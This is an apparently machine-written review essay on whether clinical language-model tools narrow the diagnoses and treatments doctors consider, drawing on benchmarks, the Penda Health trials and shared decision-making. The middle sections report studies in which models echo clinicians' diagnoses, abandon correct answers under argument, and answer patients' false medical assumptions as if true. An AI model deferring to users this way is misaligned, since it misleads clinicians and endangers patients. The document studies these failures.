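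The study's headline score makes the models look weaker than their accuracy does. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon, then divided the pentagon's area by the area that perfect accuracy would give. Area grows with the square of length, so a model that was 88% accurate on every type would score about 0.77. Grok 4, the best model, scored 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64. The models rank in almost the same order by this score as by plain accuracy (a correlation of 0.98).

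Rao and colleagues switched off optional settings that let a model reason at length before answering, so the models might do better in practice than in this study. Models built for reasoning scored higher than the others (0.76 against 0.67), but they too did worse on differentials than on final diagnoses.

A lenient rule, which requires only that the correct diagnosis appear somewhere in the differential, gives a very different impression. The medical reference publisher Epocrates describes a study in *Science* that gave OpenAI's o1 143 difficult published cases. The model's differential included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time, and 97.9% if near misses counted. A model could satisfy this rule and still omit several diseases a doctor should rule out. Neither rule checks specifically for dangerous diagnoses, which matter most to a doctor deciding whether she can stop looking.

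### How far a new finding should move a judgement

A diagnostician who has closed early will probably also be slow to respond to new findings. The script concordance test, used in medical schools, can detect this. As *ER-Reason* (2025) explains, candidates read a clinical scenario, a hypothesis and a new piece of evidence, then judge how a clinician's belief in the hypothesis should change. For the man with chest pain, the hypothesis might be a clot and the new evidence a ten-hour flight last week. Candidates answer on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely".

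Experts often disagree on such questions, so the scoring gives credit for more than one answer. Suppose six of ten experts choose "somewhat more likely", three choose "much more likely" and one chooses "no change". A candidate earns a full point for the most popular answer, half a point for "much more likely" (3/6) and a sixth of a point for "no change" (1/6).

Liam McCoy and his colleagues turned 750 of these questions into a test for LLMs, first described in the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the final version in NEJM AI, o3 scored highest of ten models, at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The better models matched or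 beat students on several of the exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

The models mostly erred by choosing the extreme answers too often and frequently changing their judgement when new information should have made no difference, rather than by sticking to a first idea. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time.

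A model that overreacts to new details can still drop a diagnosis on weak evidence. For example, it may drop the clot after reading "worse after meals" and judging reflux much more likely. But it would probably bring the clot back on reading about the flight, which a model that had settled on reflux would not do. The diagnoses a doctor sees from an overreacting model may depend heavily on which detail she typed last.

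PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible about uncertainty. The scores support this only in part, since the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o but o3, another reasoning model, did better. All of these models are now old. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) included the public questions in a collection of 30 medical benchmarks and ran 61 models on its tests, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They found that some models, especially smaller ones and Grok 4, were sensitive to the order of the answer options, which adds noise to multiple-choice tests like the one with the deleted answers.

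The method needs a large panel. *ER-Reason* uses only three emergency physicians because expert time is scarce. If one expert in ten holds a reasonable minority view, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of three randomly chosen experts will hold it, and a model that gives the minority answer will then get no credit.

### When the model has seen the clinician's list

In the GPT-4 trial, the model often repeated physicians' diagnoses. It repeated all three in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Several of the trial's researchers have now studied this echoing in many more models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-80B and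 Llama 3.3-70B. The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which gave 21 versions in total.

Each version received each case in three forms: the case alone, the case with an expert clinician's differential diagnosis and proposed next steps, and the case with a misleading version of that input. The researchers ran every combination 20 times because a model's answers vary from run to run. Whenever they included a clinician's input, they told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

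The models' answers still moved closer to the expert clinician's. Their lists shared at least three diagnoses with hers in 65.8% of runs without her input and 93.5% with it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The starting figure for diagnoses is high because a good model and a good clinician will often list the same diseases. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the lists that physicians had written in the earlier trial, and the share with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

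Expert input raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every version improved. The gain is less impressive because the expert's list included the correct diagnosis, so the model only had to copy it. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate copying from better reasoning.

The researchers made the misleading input by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replacing the next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose. The models then listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while two versions of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern.

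The average loss of 5.4 points is small compared with the gain of 20.4, but it affects the patients for whom a second opinion matters most. A doctor who has already listed the clot doesn't need help thinking of it, but if she has left it out, showing the model her list makes the model less likely to mention it.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a clinician is right about 700 of 1,000 patients. An independent model agrees with her on 80% of the patients she gets right, which is 560, and on 20% of those she gets wrong, which is 60. When the two agree, she is right in 560 of 620 cases, or about 90%. A model that tends to repeat her answer agrees with her on 95% of the patients she gets right (665) and 80% of those she gets wrong (240). When this model agrees, she is right in 665 of 905 cases, or about 73%, which is only slightly above her overall accuracy of 70%.

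In general, agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by

(rate of agreement when she is right) / (rate of agreement when she is wrong).

This ratio is 80/20 = 4 for the independent model and 95/80, or about 1.2, for the echoing one.

In this example, a disagreement is equally informative whichever model it comes from. The clinician is right in 37% of the cases where the independent model disagrees with her (140 of 380) and in 37% of the cases where the echoing model does (35 of 95). But the echoing model disagrees with only 60 of her 300 mistakes, while the independent model disagrees with 240.

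A model's agreement may also be weak evidence against a particular dangerous disease. Suppose the 1,000 patients all have chest pain, the clinician diagnoses reflux in every one, and 50 of the 300 she gets wrong have a clot. Suppose also that each model agrees with her mistakes equally often whatever the true disease. Then 10 of the 620 patients on whom the independent model agrees have a clot (1.6%), compared with 40 of the 905 for the echoing model (4.4%). Under the assumptions made earlier for the 52-year-old man, testing is worthwhile when the chance of a clot is above about 1%, so she should keep looking for one even after the independent model agrees. Under Kline and colleagues' more realistic threshold of 1.8%, she could stop after the independent model agrees, but not after the echoing model does.

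Lopez and colleagues continued some of their conversations with language models by having a simulated clinician argue for a diagnosis the model had not chosen. GPT-4o switched 100% of the time when it had been wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it had been right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. If a doctor and GPT-4o disagree and each is equally likely to be right, a switch by GPT-4o to the doctor's diagnosis raises the probability that the doctor is right from 50% to about 51%.

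GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting switched to the correct diagnosis only 26.3% of the time and to the wrong one 6.2% of the time. If it switches, the new diagnosis has about an 81% chance of being correct. However, it usually keeps its wrong diagnoses too. Lopez and colleagues call such models dogmatic and suggest treating them as a separate second opinion rather than as a partner in discussion.

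Whether the clinician gave reasons for her diagnosis also mattered, but it affected the models in opposite ways. Run without reasoning, GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when she only stated her own diagnosis. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues speculate that Sonnet may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement but examine an argument more critically.

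### Ways to reduce echoing

Lopez and colleagues tested three wording changes with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They described the user as an inexperienced clinician, added a sentence before the clinician's input saying that she was not confident in her reasoning, or did both. Before these changes, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of runs with misleading input, compared with 75.5% when it worked alone. All three changes closed the gap for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recovered, and none of the models lost the benefit of expert input.

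Adding a sentence about uncertainty takes almost no effort, but the software would have to do it automatically, because a doctor who is confident and wrong has no reason to type it.

The changes in wording helped less with the most harmful recommendations. Clinicians had rated each misleading next step by the harm it could do, from mild to fatal. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in its 20 runs per case. With the changed wording, the figure was between 37.0% and 51.9%, which shows no sign of an improvement. These percentages fit a total of 27 such steps, so the apparent increase to 51.9% may be only three steps and could easily be chance.

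Another safeguard was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 versions, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones. The reduction in harm would be smaller in practice, because the 32.1% counts every step that appeared in even one of the 20 runs, whereas a doctor who asks once sees only one run. A step that appears in 2 of 20 runs would reach her 10% of the time. If a hospital also applied the filter to the differential, it could discard a rare diagnosis that the model raises only occasionally.

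Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the model's differential before entering one's own, at least for models that readily conform.

### Diagnoses that patients bring

Patients also put diagnoses into their questions. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer the public. In each, the patient had assumed something false or unsafe, and the clinician corrected the assumption instead of answering the question as asked. In an example modelled on these, someone finds a small lump in the armpit and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. A physician would say that lymphoma is rare and consider other causes of the lump.

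The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and separately scored whether each model challenged a false assumption and whether it gave the requested information anyway.

| Model | Challenged a false assumption | Answered as if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 50% | 74% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% |

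The two columns for GPT-5 add up to 161%, so at least 61 of its 100 answers must be counted in both. Physicians read ten answers in which GPT-5 had challenged an assumption and found that the correction took up 5% of the text or less in three of them. They also noticed that when a patient assumed a diagnosis, the models discussed that disease without first asking about the wider symptoms. A doctor who typed the same assumption might get the same kind of answer, but the study did not test this.

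Telling the models to look for false assumptions before answering made little difference. GPT-5 still answered as asked 72% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 60% to 55%. When the researchers told the models what the false assumptions were, using the clinicians' replies, GPT-5 still answered as if they were true in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%. The models therefore seem to have more trouble withholding an answer the user has asked for than spotting the mistake.

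The researchers chose only questions that a clinician had redirected, so the rates do not measure how often models mislead patients in general. They also do not measure how often a model would wrongly challenge a patient's sound assumption, as it might if developers trained it too hard to challenge assumptions.

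## What has been observed in clinics and hospitals

Researchers have followed LLM tools through tens of thousands of real consultations, but they have measured errors, prescriptions and recoveries rather than the range of possibilities clinicians considered. Patient records usually contain the chosen diagnosis and little about the alternatives the clinician considered and rejected. Studies of real care can therefore show whether AI changes what clinicians do, but they give only hints about whether it makes them consider fewer possibilities.

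### A tool that checks what the clinician has written

Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, in which Penda gave half of its clinicians, chosen at random, a tool called AI Consult.

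AI Consult responds to what the clinician has already entered. Each time she completes a field in the electronic record, such as notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that she can open or ignore, and a red alert opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her entry or leave it. Penda first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

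The clinician commits to her own judgment at each step before seeing advice about it, but advice about one step can still influence the next. For example, an alert about her notes could mention a disease before she has entered a diagnosis.

Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the AI tool rated a random sample of the records. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

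Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained a diagnostic error (an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 is chance). Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one. A more worrying limitation is that the physicians saw only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, so part of their advantage may reflect longer notes rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

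### Options added and removed

The physicians also ticked off specific problems in each record, and some of these bear on the option set:

| Problem in the record | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Key details of the history missing | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Key tests missing | 36.5% | 32.9% |
| Unjustified tests ordered | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Main diagnosis more specific than the evidence supports | 26.5% | 23.7% |
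| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |

Only the differences in missing history, missing tests and wrong main diagnoses were statistically significant. The records therefore show no sign that clinicians with the tool asked fewer questions or ordered fewer tests, as they would if it made them stop early. But AI Consult directly prompts clinicians for missing details and tests, so a clinician could order a test because of an alert without considering another disease.

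An additional diagnosis in the last row is a second condition that the patient also has, such as anaemia in someone with a cough. That row therefore does not measure whether clinicians considered alternatives. The row above it is closer to premature closure. It covers errors such as recording an allergy as the cause of a runny nose when nothing in the record points to one. These errors were slightly less common with AI, but the difference could be chance (*P* = 0.07).

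One of the published examples shows why a longer list of diagnoses can mislead. A two-year-old had been vomiting, and the clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult raised a red alert because a blood test showed anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record but kept the tonsillitis diagnosis. The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the child had no fever and had tested negative for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause.

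In other examples from Korom and colleagues, clinicians ordered a swab for vaginal discharge and removed an unnecessary antibiotic from a child's treatment. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She said that on any other day the child would have gone home. These cases show that the tool can add options as well as remove them, but they are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often either happens.

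A green tick next to a wrong diagnosis could have falsely confirmed the clinician's view. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. These figures include visits in which the tool ran silently and the clinician saw no rating. The model had also read the clinician's diagnosis before judging it, and GPT-4o is prone to echoing what it reads.

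### A trial that followed the patients

In a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026). Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or having a missed diagnosis within 14 days.

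Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. A panel of Kenyan family physicians again rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

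The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. If anything, these clinicians seem to have used too little of the advice rather than simply deferring to it.

Clinicians with AI classified 50% of eligible patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes, while clinicians without it classified 54% (*P* = 0.023), which could be a sign of narrowing. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI had recognised some of these patients as already diabetic, which would make the lower figure an improvement. Alerts about the complaint that brought the patient in may instead have drawn clinicians' attention away from diabetes. The difference may also be due to chance, because the trial had many secondary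 outcomes and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

### A second examination of the same patients

The Penda studies assessed diagnoses largely from what clinicians wrote down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), an on-site physician independently re-examined and treated each patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions for each. They then read an LLM's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

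Health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. This difference supports the suspicion that AI can improve the record more than the decision, and makes the favourable ratings at Penda less convincing.

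After reading the feedback, health workers dropped malaria tests that would have been negative, which was the right choice, at least in hindsight. They also added tests for urinary infection and anaemia in patients who turned out to have neither. The additions offset the removals, so a count of total tests could fail to show either change.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. Their review was supposed to filter out bad suggestions, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

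The health workers may have accepted suggestions more freely because their plans did not affect any patient's treatment. But the study recorded each health worker's plans for real patients before and after the advice, so it could reveal a dropped test or diagnosis that a comparison of finished records would not show.

### Older evidence from electrocardiograms and colonoscopy

Clinicians accepted wrong answers from machines long before LLMs. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots. If both figures refer to all the wrong readings, about two in five of the accepted errors led to such treatment.

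This is evidence of automation bias with real consequences, but it does not show whether premature closure occurred. A clinician who accepted the reading may never have looked at the trace, or may have studied it, considered other rhythms and agreed with the computer.

Another concern is that clinicians may get worse at working without AI. In a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found growths less often after their centres had introduced AI than before. Agweyu and colleagues cite this study when they warn that reliance on automated reasoning could erode skills.

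A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused such a decline, because other things may have changed too. Suppose doctors find growths in 40% of patients over 60 and 20% of younger patients. If half of the patients they examine without AI are over 60, the detection rate is 30%. Once AI is introduced, they might use it mainly for older patients, so that only a quarter of those examined without it are over 60. The rate without AI then falls to 25%, even though no doctor has lost any skill. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for unrecorded differences, such as tiredness from a heavier workload.

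Even if AI did cause the decline, the study would provide little evidence about narrowing, because the doctors saw no AI suggestions during these examinations. A doctor who has come to rely on the software to point out growths may search less carefully when it is off, which resembles ending a search early. She may also have become worse at recognising growths in view, which is a loss of skill rather than premature closure.

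### What clinicians and incident reports say

Buck, Doctor and colleagues (2022), in *General Practitioners’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems*, interviewed 18 German GPs in spring 2020. One feared that a GP who had received a suggestion might not consider further diagnoses. Another worried about being put on a completely wrong track. A third, by contrast, feared that AI would lead to too much testing by recommending examinations he would put last. Only four of the 18 had any experience with AI systems, so the interviews don't show that premature closure happens when GPs use AI.

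Users of the later tools were mostly enthusiastic. In Penda's survey, all 36 respondents with AI Consult said it improved the quality of their care, though 21 of the 57 clinicians who had it did not reply. One respondent wanted the tool to make diagnosis "more broader", and another complained that it kept changing its approach to treatment. Satisfaction is weak evidence that a tool improves care. The Nigerian health workers overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, but the physicians who examined the same patients saw little benefit.

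Penda's usage logs show that clinicians adapted to the tool. The share of visits in which at least one of the tool's first ratings was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the group where the tool ran silently. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as learning. Some of it may be, but Penda also tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, told them how they ranked against colleagues and coached them to improve. Under that pressure, clinicians may have learned to write what the tool accepts.

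Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, who died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. If the clinician had seen them, she might have considered more possibilities. In three reports from the AI group, including one about a misdiagnosis involving a peptic ulcer in a child, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. The reviewers found no case in which its advice had caused harm. However, staff file reports when they notice harm or a near miss, so the reports would not capture cases in which a clinician dropped a diagnosis that the patient turned out not to have.

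### Why closure is hard to observe in real care

If the record of the 52-year-old man with chest pain lists only reflux and tablets, it doesn't show whether his doctor ruled out a clot without writing it down, never thought of one, or stopped considering it after reading the AI's answer. A second examination, as in Nigeria, can show what she missed but not why.

Doctors may also turn to AI for their hardest cases, which would distort comparisons between visits with and without it. One of the German GPs would use it only for rare diseases or when stuck. Suppose a practice sees 800 simple cases, for which doctors consider two diagnoses each, and 200 complex ones, for which they consider five. They use AI in 80 of the simple cases and 120 of the complex ones. If AI has no effect, doctors consider an average of 3.8 diagnoses in visits with AI and 2.3 in visits without it. If AI instead makes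 them drop one diagnosis in each complex case where they use it, the average with AI falls to 3.2. That is still higher than 2.3, so AI would appear to increase the number of diagnoses doctors consider.

Penda avoided this problem by assigning the tool to clinicians at random and running it automatically at every visit. But random assignment does not help when nobody learns what was wrong with the patient. In the first Penda study, follow-up calls reached only about 39% of patients, and about 96% of those reached felt better, whether or not their clinician had AI. Patients' behaviour can even make the wrong decision look better. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

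Serious harm is also rare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in outcomes such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. Dropping a diagnosis does direct harm only when that diagnosis was correct. If 5% of patients like the man with chest pain have a clot, and AI makes doctors stop considering a clot in 10% of patients regardless of who has one, doctors would miss one more clot for every 200 patients. The other 19 patients in whom they stopped considering a clot would not have one, so their outcomes would not show that anything had gone wrong.

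## What a narrowed list does to shared decision-making

Suppose a patient has a cancer with three reasonable treatments, and his doctor mentions only one. He can ask about its risks, talk it over with his family, and accept or refuse it, but he cannot choose either of the other two if he has never heard of them. He has lost that choice even if his doctor would have recommended the same treatment after considering all three.

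### Where an option drops out of the conversation

*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) divides the process into three kinds of conversation. In team talk, the clinician tells the patient there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about goals. In option talk, they compare the alternatives, including the likely benefits and harms of each. In decision talk, they reach a decision that reflects what the patient now prefers, guided by the clinician's experience.

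Narrowing can affect all three stages. A doctor who has only one treatment in mind has no choice to offer the patient, so team talk becomes a request for consent. If she has two of three possible treatments in mind, option talk can still seem complete, because carefully comparing two treatments doesn't reveal a third. By decision talk, the patient is forming his preferences from what he has heard, and he may be entirely satisfied with the result.

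The timing of the AI's advice could matter. Elwyn and colleagues put goals in the first step because goals help to identify which options are worth discussing. If a recommendation appears when the doctor opens the record, she may have settled on a treatment before she learns that her patient is a carpenter. She can still go back, and Elwyn and colleagues drew their model as a loop, which 57% of the surveyed clinicians with a preference favoured over a straight line. If the patient mentions his work late in the visit, that could remind her of a gentler treatment, but he would have to mention it without knowing that such a treatment exists.

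The model revises an earlier one, *Shared decision making* (2012), whose steps were choice, option and decision talk. During the revision, one of 19 expert advisers objected that the draft no longer made the essential point that there is a decision to be made, and the researchers restored it. They also surveyed 316 doctors, and 59% agreed that the new model could help in practice. This is evidence that clinicians find the steps sensible, but it does not show whether patients do better when clinicians follow them. Patients had little say in the revision, because only 7 of the 153 people who completed a wider survey described themselves mainly as patients.

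A doctor can share a decision with a patient without listing every conceivable treatment. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge that some patients feel anxious when they hear there are alternatives, and that others want to know the options without taking full responsibility for the decision. The carpenter can ask his doctor to choose for him, which is different from her choosing because he never knew there was a decision to make.

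### Three treatments and a hidden weight

The carpenter's treatments differ in how many patients are alive after five years and how many are left with permanent numbness in their hands. An AI that ranks by survival puts treatment A first. Whether A is best for him depends on how bad he considers the numbness, which a simple score can express:

score = survival − *w* × side-effect rate

The weight *w* is how bad he considers the numbness compared with dying within five years. At *w* = 0.05, he considers the numbness a twentieth as bad.

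| Treatment | Five-year survival | Lasting numbness | Score at *w* = 0.05 | Score at *w* = 0.11 | Score at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 78.5 | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| B | 78% | 10% | 77.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 |
| C | 77% | 2% | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.6 |

A is the best choice at *w* = 0.05 and C is the best at *w* = 0.2. A and C tie when 80 − 30*w* = 77 − 2*w*, which gives *w* = 3/28, or about 0.11, but B is slightly better than both at that point. B is better than A when *w* is above 0.10 and worse than C when *w* is above 0.125, so it is the best choice only for patients in that narrow range.

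The same comparison is easier to discuss in numbers of people. Among 100 patients, choosing A instead of C prevents three deaths within five years and leaves 28 more people with numb hands, or about nine for each death prevented. Some patients would accept that exchange at once, but a carpenter who expects to lose his livelihood might not.

Ranking by survival alone sets *w* at zero, even if nobody has thought about a weight, and any weight below 0.10 would give the same recommendation. If the doctor sees only "treatment A", she cannot tell whether A won by a wide margin or would have lost if numbness had been weighted slightly differently.

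### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

Philosophers argued about this problem before LLMs were used in medicine. Their example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system trained by oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It ranked cancer treatments mainly by disease-free survival and sorted them into green (recommended), amber (for consideration) and red (not recommended).

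The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that ranking treatments this way covertly fixed one value in advance for every patient. Two people with the same tumour may want different things, and a ranked list can make a choice between values look like a calculation with one right answer. McDougall thought it was too late for the doctor to bring in the patient's values once the list was on the screen. In her view the patient's goals should determine the ranking, and a patient who can only react to a finished one has a smaller part in the decision.

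The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had failed to separate advice from decisions. He argued that software can report what the evidence favours and leave the choice to doctor and patient, and that machine learning might even make advice more personal by drawing on more data about similar patients. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall answered that she was not predicting disaster and that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

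In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) still distinguish advice from decisions, but they share much of the other side's worry about values. They write that doctors already disagreed about how much weight to give disease-free survival, and that IBM's choice made one side's view the default. They also fear that oncologists might grow used to Watson's answers and question them too little. They think a doctor who justifies a treatment by telling the patient that Watson ranked it first does worse than one who presents it as her own recommendation, because the patient can at least challenge a doctor who is in the room.

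Advice can turn into a decision without anyone intending it when the doctor's list of options narrows. Di Nucci's distinction protects the carpenter only if his doctor still has B and C in mind when she reads the advice. If she stops thinking about them, the software's advice has in effect become the decision, although she signs the prescription and believes she made the choice.

Researchers usually tested Watson by measuring concordance, or how often its recommendations matched those of human experts, which would not have detected this. In the studies that Di Nucci and colleagues review, concordance was 96.4% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer in India, 83% overall in Thailand and around 40% in some South Korean work. The Indian and Thai studies counted a match if the experts' treatment was anywhere in the green or amber group. A list with A in green and both B and C in red would therefore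 count as a match for an oncologist who chose A, even though it steered her away from the two treatments that the carpenter might prefer. Some of the disagreement in Thailand arose because local oncologists preferred non-US guidelines for some cancers, so the rankings evidently reflected the habits of a particular medical culture as well as evidence.

Some philosophers also object that a patient needs to know why one treatment ranks above another to decide rationally, and that nobody can tell him this if the ranking comes from a network with millions of adjustable numbers. His doctor could tell him that C has a low score and list its side effects, but not why it scored low or whether the reason applies to him. Their opponents point out that medicine has always relied on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Gerdes takes a middle position in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, arguing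 that rigorous validation of a model supplies much of the explanation that shared decisions need. Validated survival and side-effect figures for all three treatments would probably help the carpenter more than an account of how the software works. Even a clear explanation of A's score would not help him consider an option that nobody has shown him.

### Adjustable values and displayed lists

McDougall's remedy was software that adapts to each patient's values. In the example, the carpenter could move a slider for *w* and watch the recommendation change. Under a related proposal, patients would complete a questionnaire about their attitudes to risk, like those financial advisers use, and their answers would set the software's thresholds.

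Diagnostic thresholds also depend on values. For the 52-year-old man with chest pain, the testing threshold of about 1% assumed 100 units of harm for a missed clot and 1 for a needless test. Those harms could reasonably differ from one patient to another. If he dreads scans so much that a needless one does him 10 units of harm, the threshold becomes 10/110, or about 9%, and at a 5% probability of a clot he would rather not be tested. Software that shows the doctor only "test" or "no test" makes this choice for him. If it showed her the 5% instead, she could discuss the choice with him, though she might not.

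Adjustable values answer part of the objection by making the weight visible and letting it vary. But few people have ever compared numb hands with death on a numerical scale, and the wording of a question can change their answer. Patients who skip the question still need a default *w*, which someone else has to choose for them.

The score may also be more sensitive to the data than it looks. A slider that switches from B to C at exactly 0.125 gives a false impression of precision, because the survival figures for B and C differ by only one point. If C's true survival rate is 76% and not 77%, a patient must give numbness a weight above 0.25 before C beats B. If it is 78%, C beats B for anyone who minds the numbness at all.

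Moving the slider cannot bring back a treatment that the software has left out. Suppose the developers dropped C because it has the lowest survival. For a patient with *w* = 0.5, C would have scored 76, the highest of the three. He would instead see B ahead of A, 73 to 65, and conclude that the tool had taken his values into account.

A displayed list deals with that problem better. If the screen shows all three treatments with their survival and side-effect figures, the carpenter can compare 28 more cases of numbness with three fewer deaths without converting his feelings into a number. He can also see how close the treatments are. But the doctor usually sees the screen first and may read out only the top line. The list also has to be complete, which often means including waiting or no treatment. A full list with outcomes therefore seems a better starting point for shared decisions than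 a single recommendation with adjustable values. The slider could then help patients who want it.

Another idea is to tell clinicians which values a tool favours. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a paper in NEJM AI, led by Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, that proposes labels to do this. It notes that some tools may put saving money first, while others may favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. According to *Clinical AI needs visible value labels*, developers would run a tool on a library of cases in which values conflict and publish how it behaved. A label might show that a tool's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. Even if they did match those of most patients, they might not suit the carpenter, whose preferences may be unusual.

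Researchers have begun to develop tests that could supply data for such labels. Basu (2026) notes that nobody had measured how clinical LLMs respond when patients state their values, though this is central to shared decision-making. He tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on cases derived from 98,759 anonymised notes of visits by patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the carpenter's case, such a test would give a model the same facts with and without a sentence about how much he needs his hands, and check whether that sentence moved the recommendation from A towards C.

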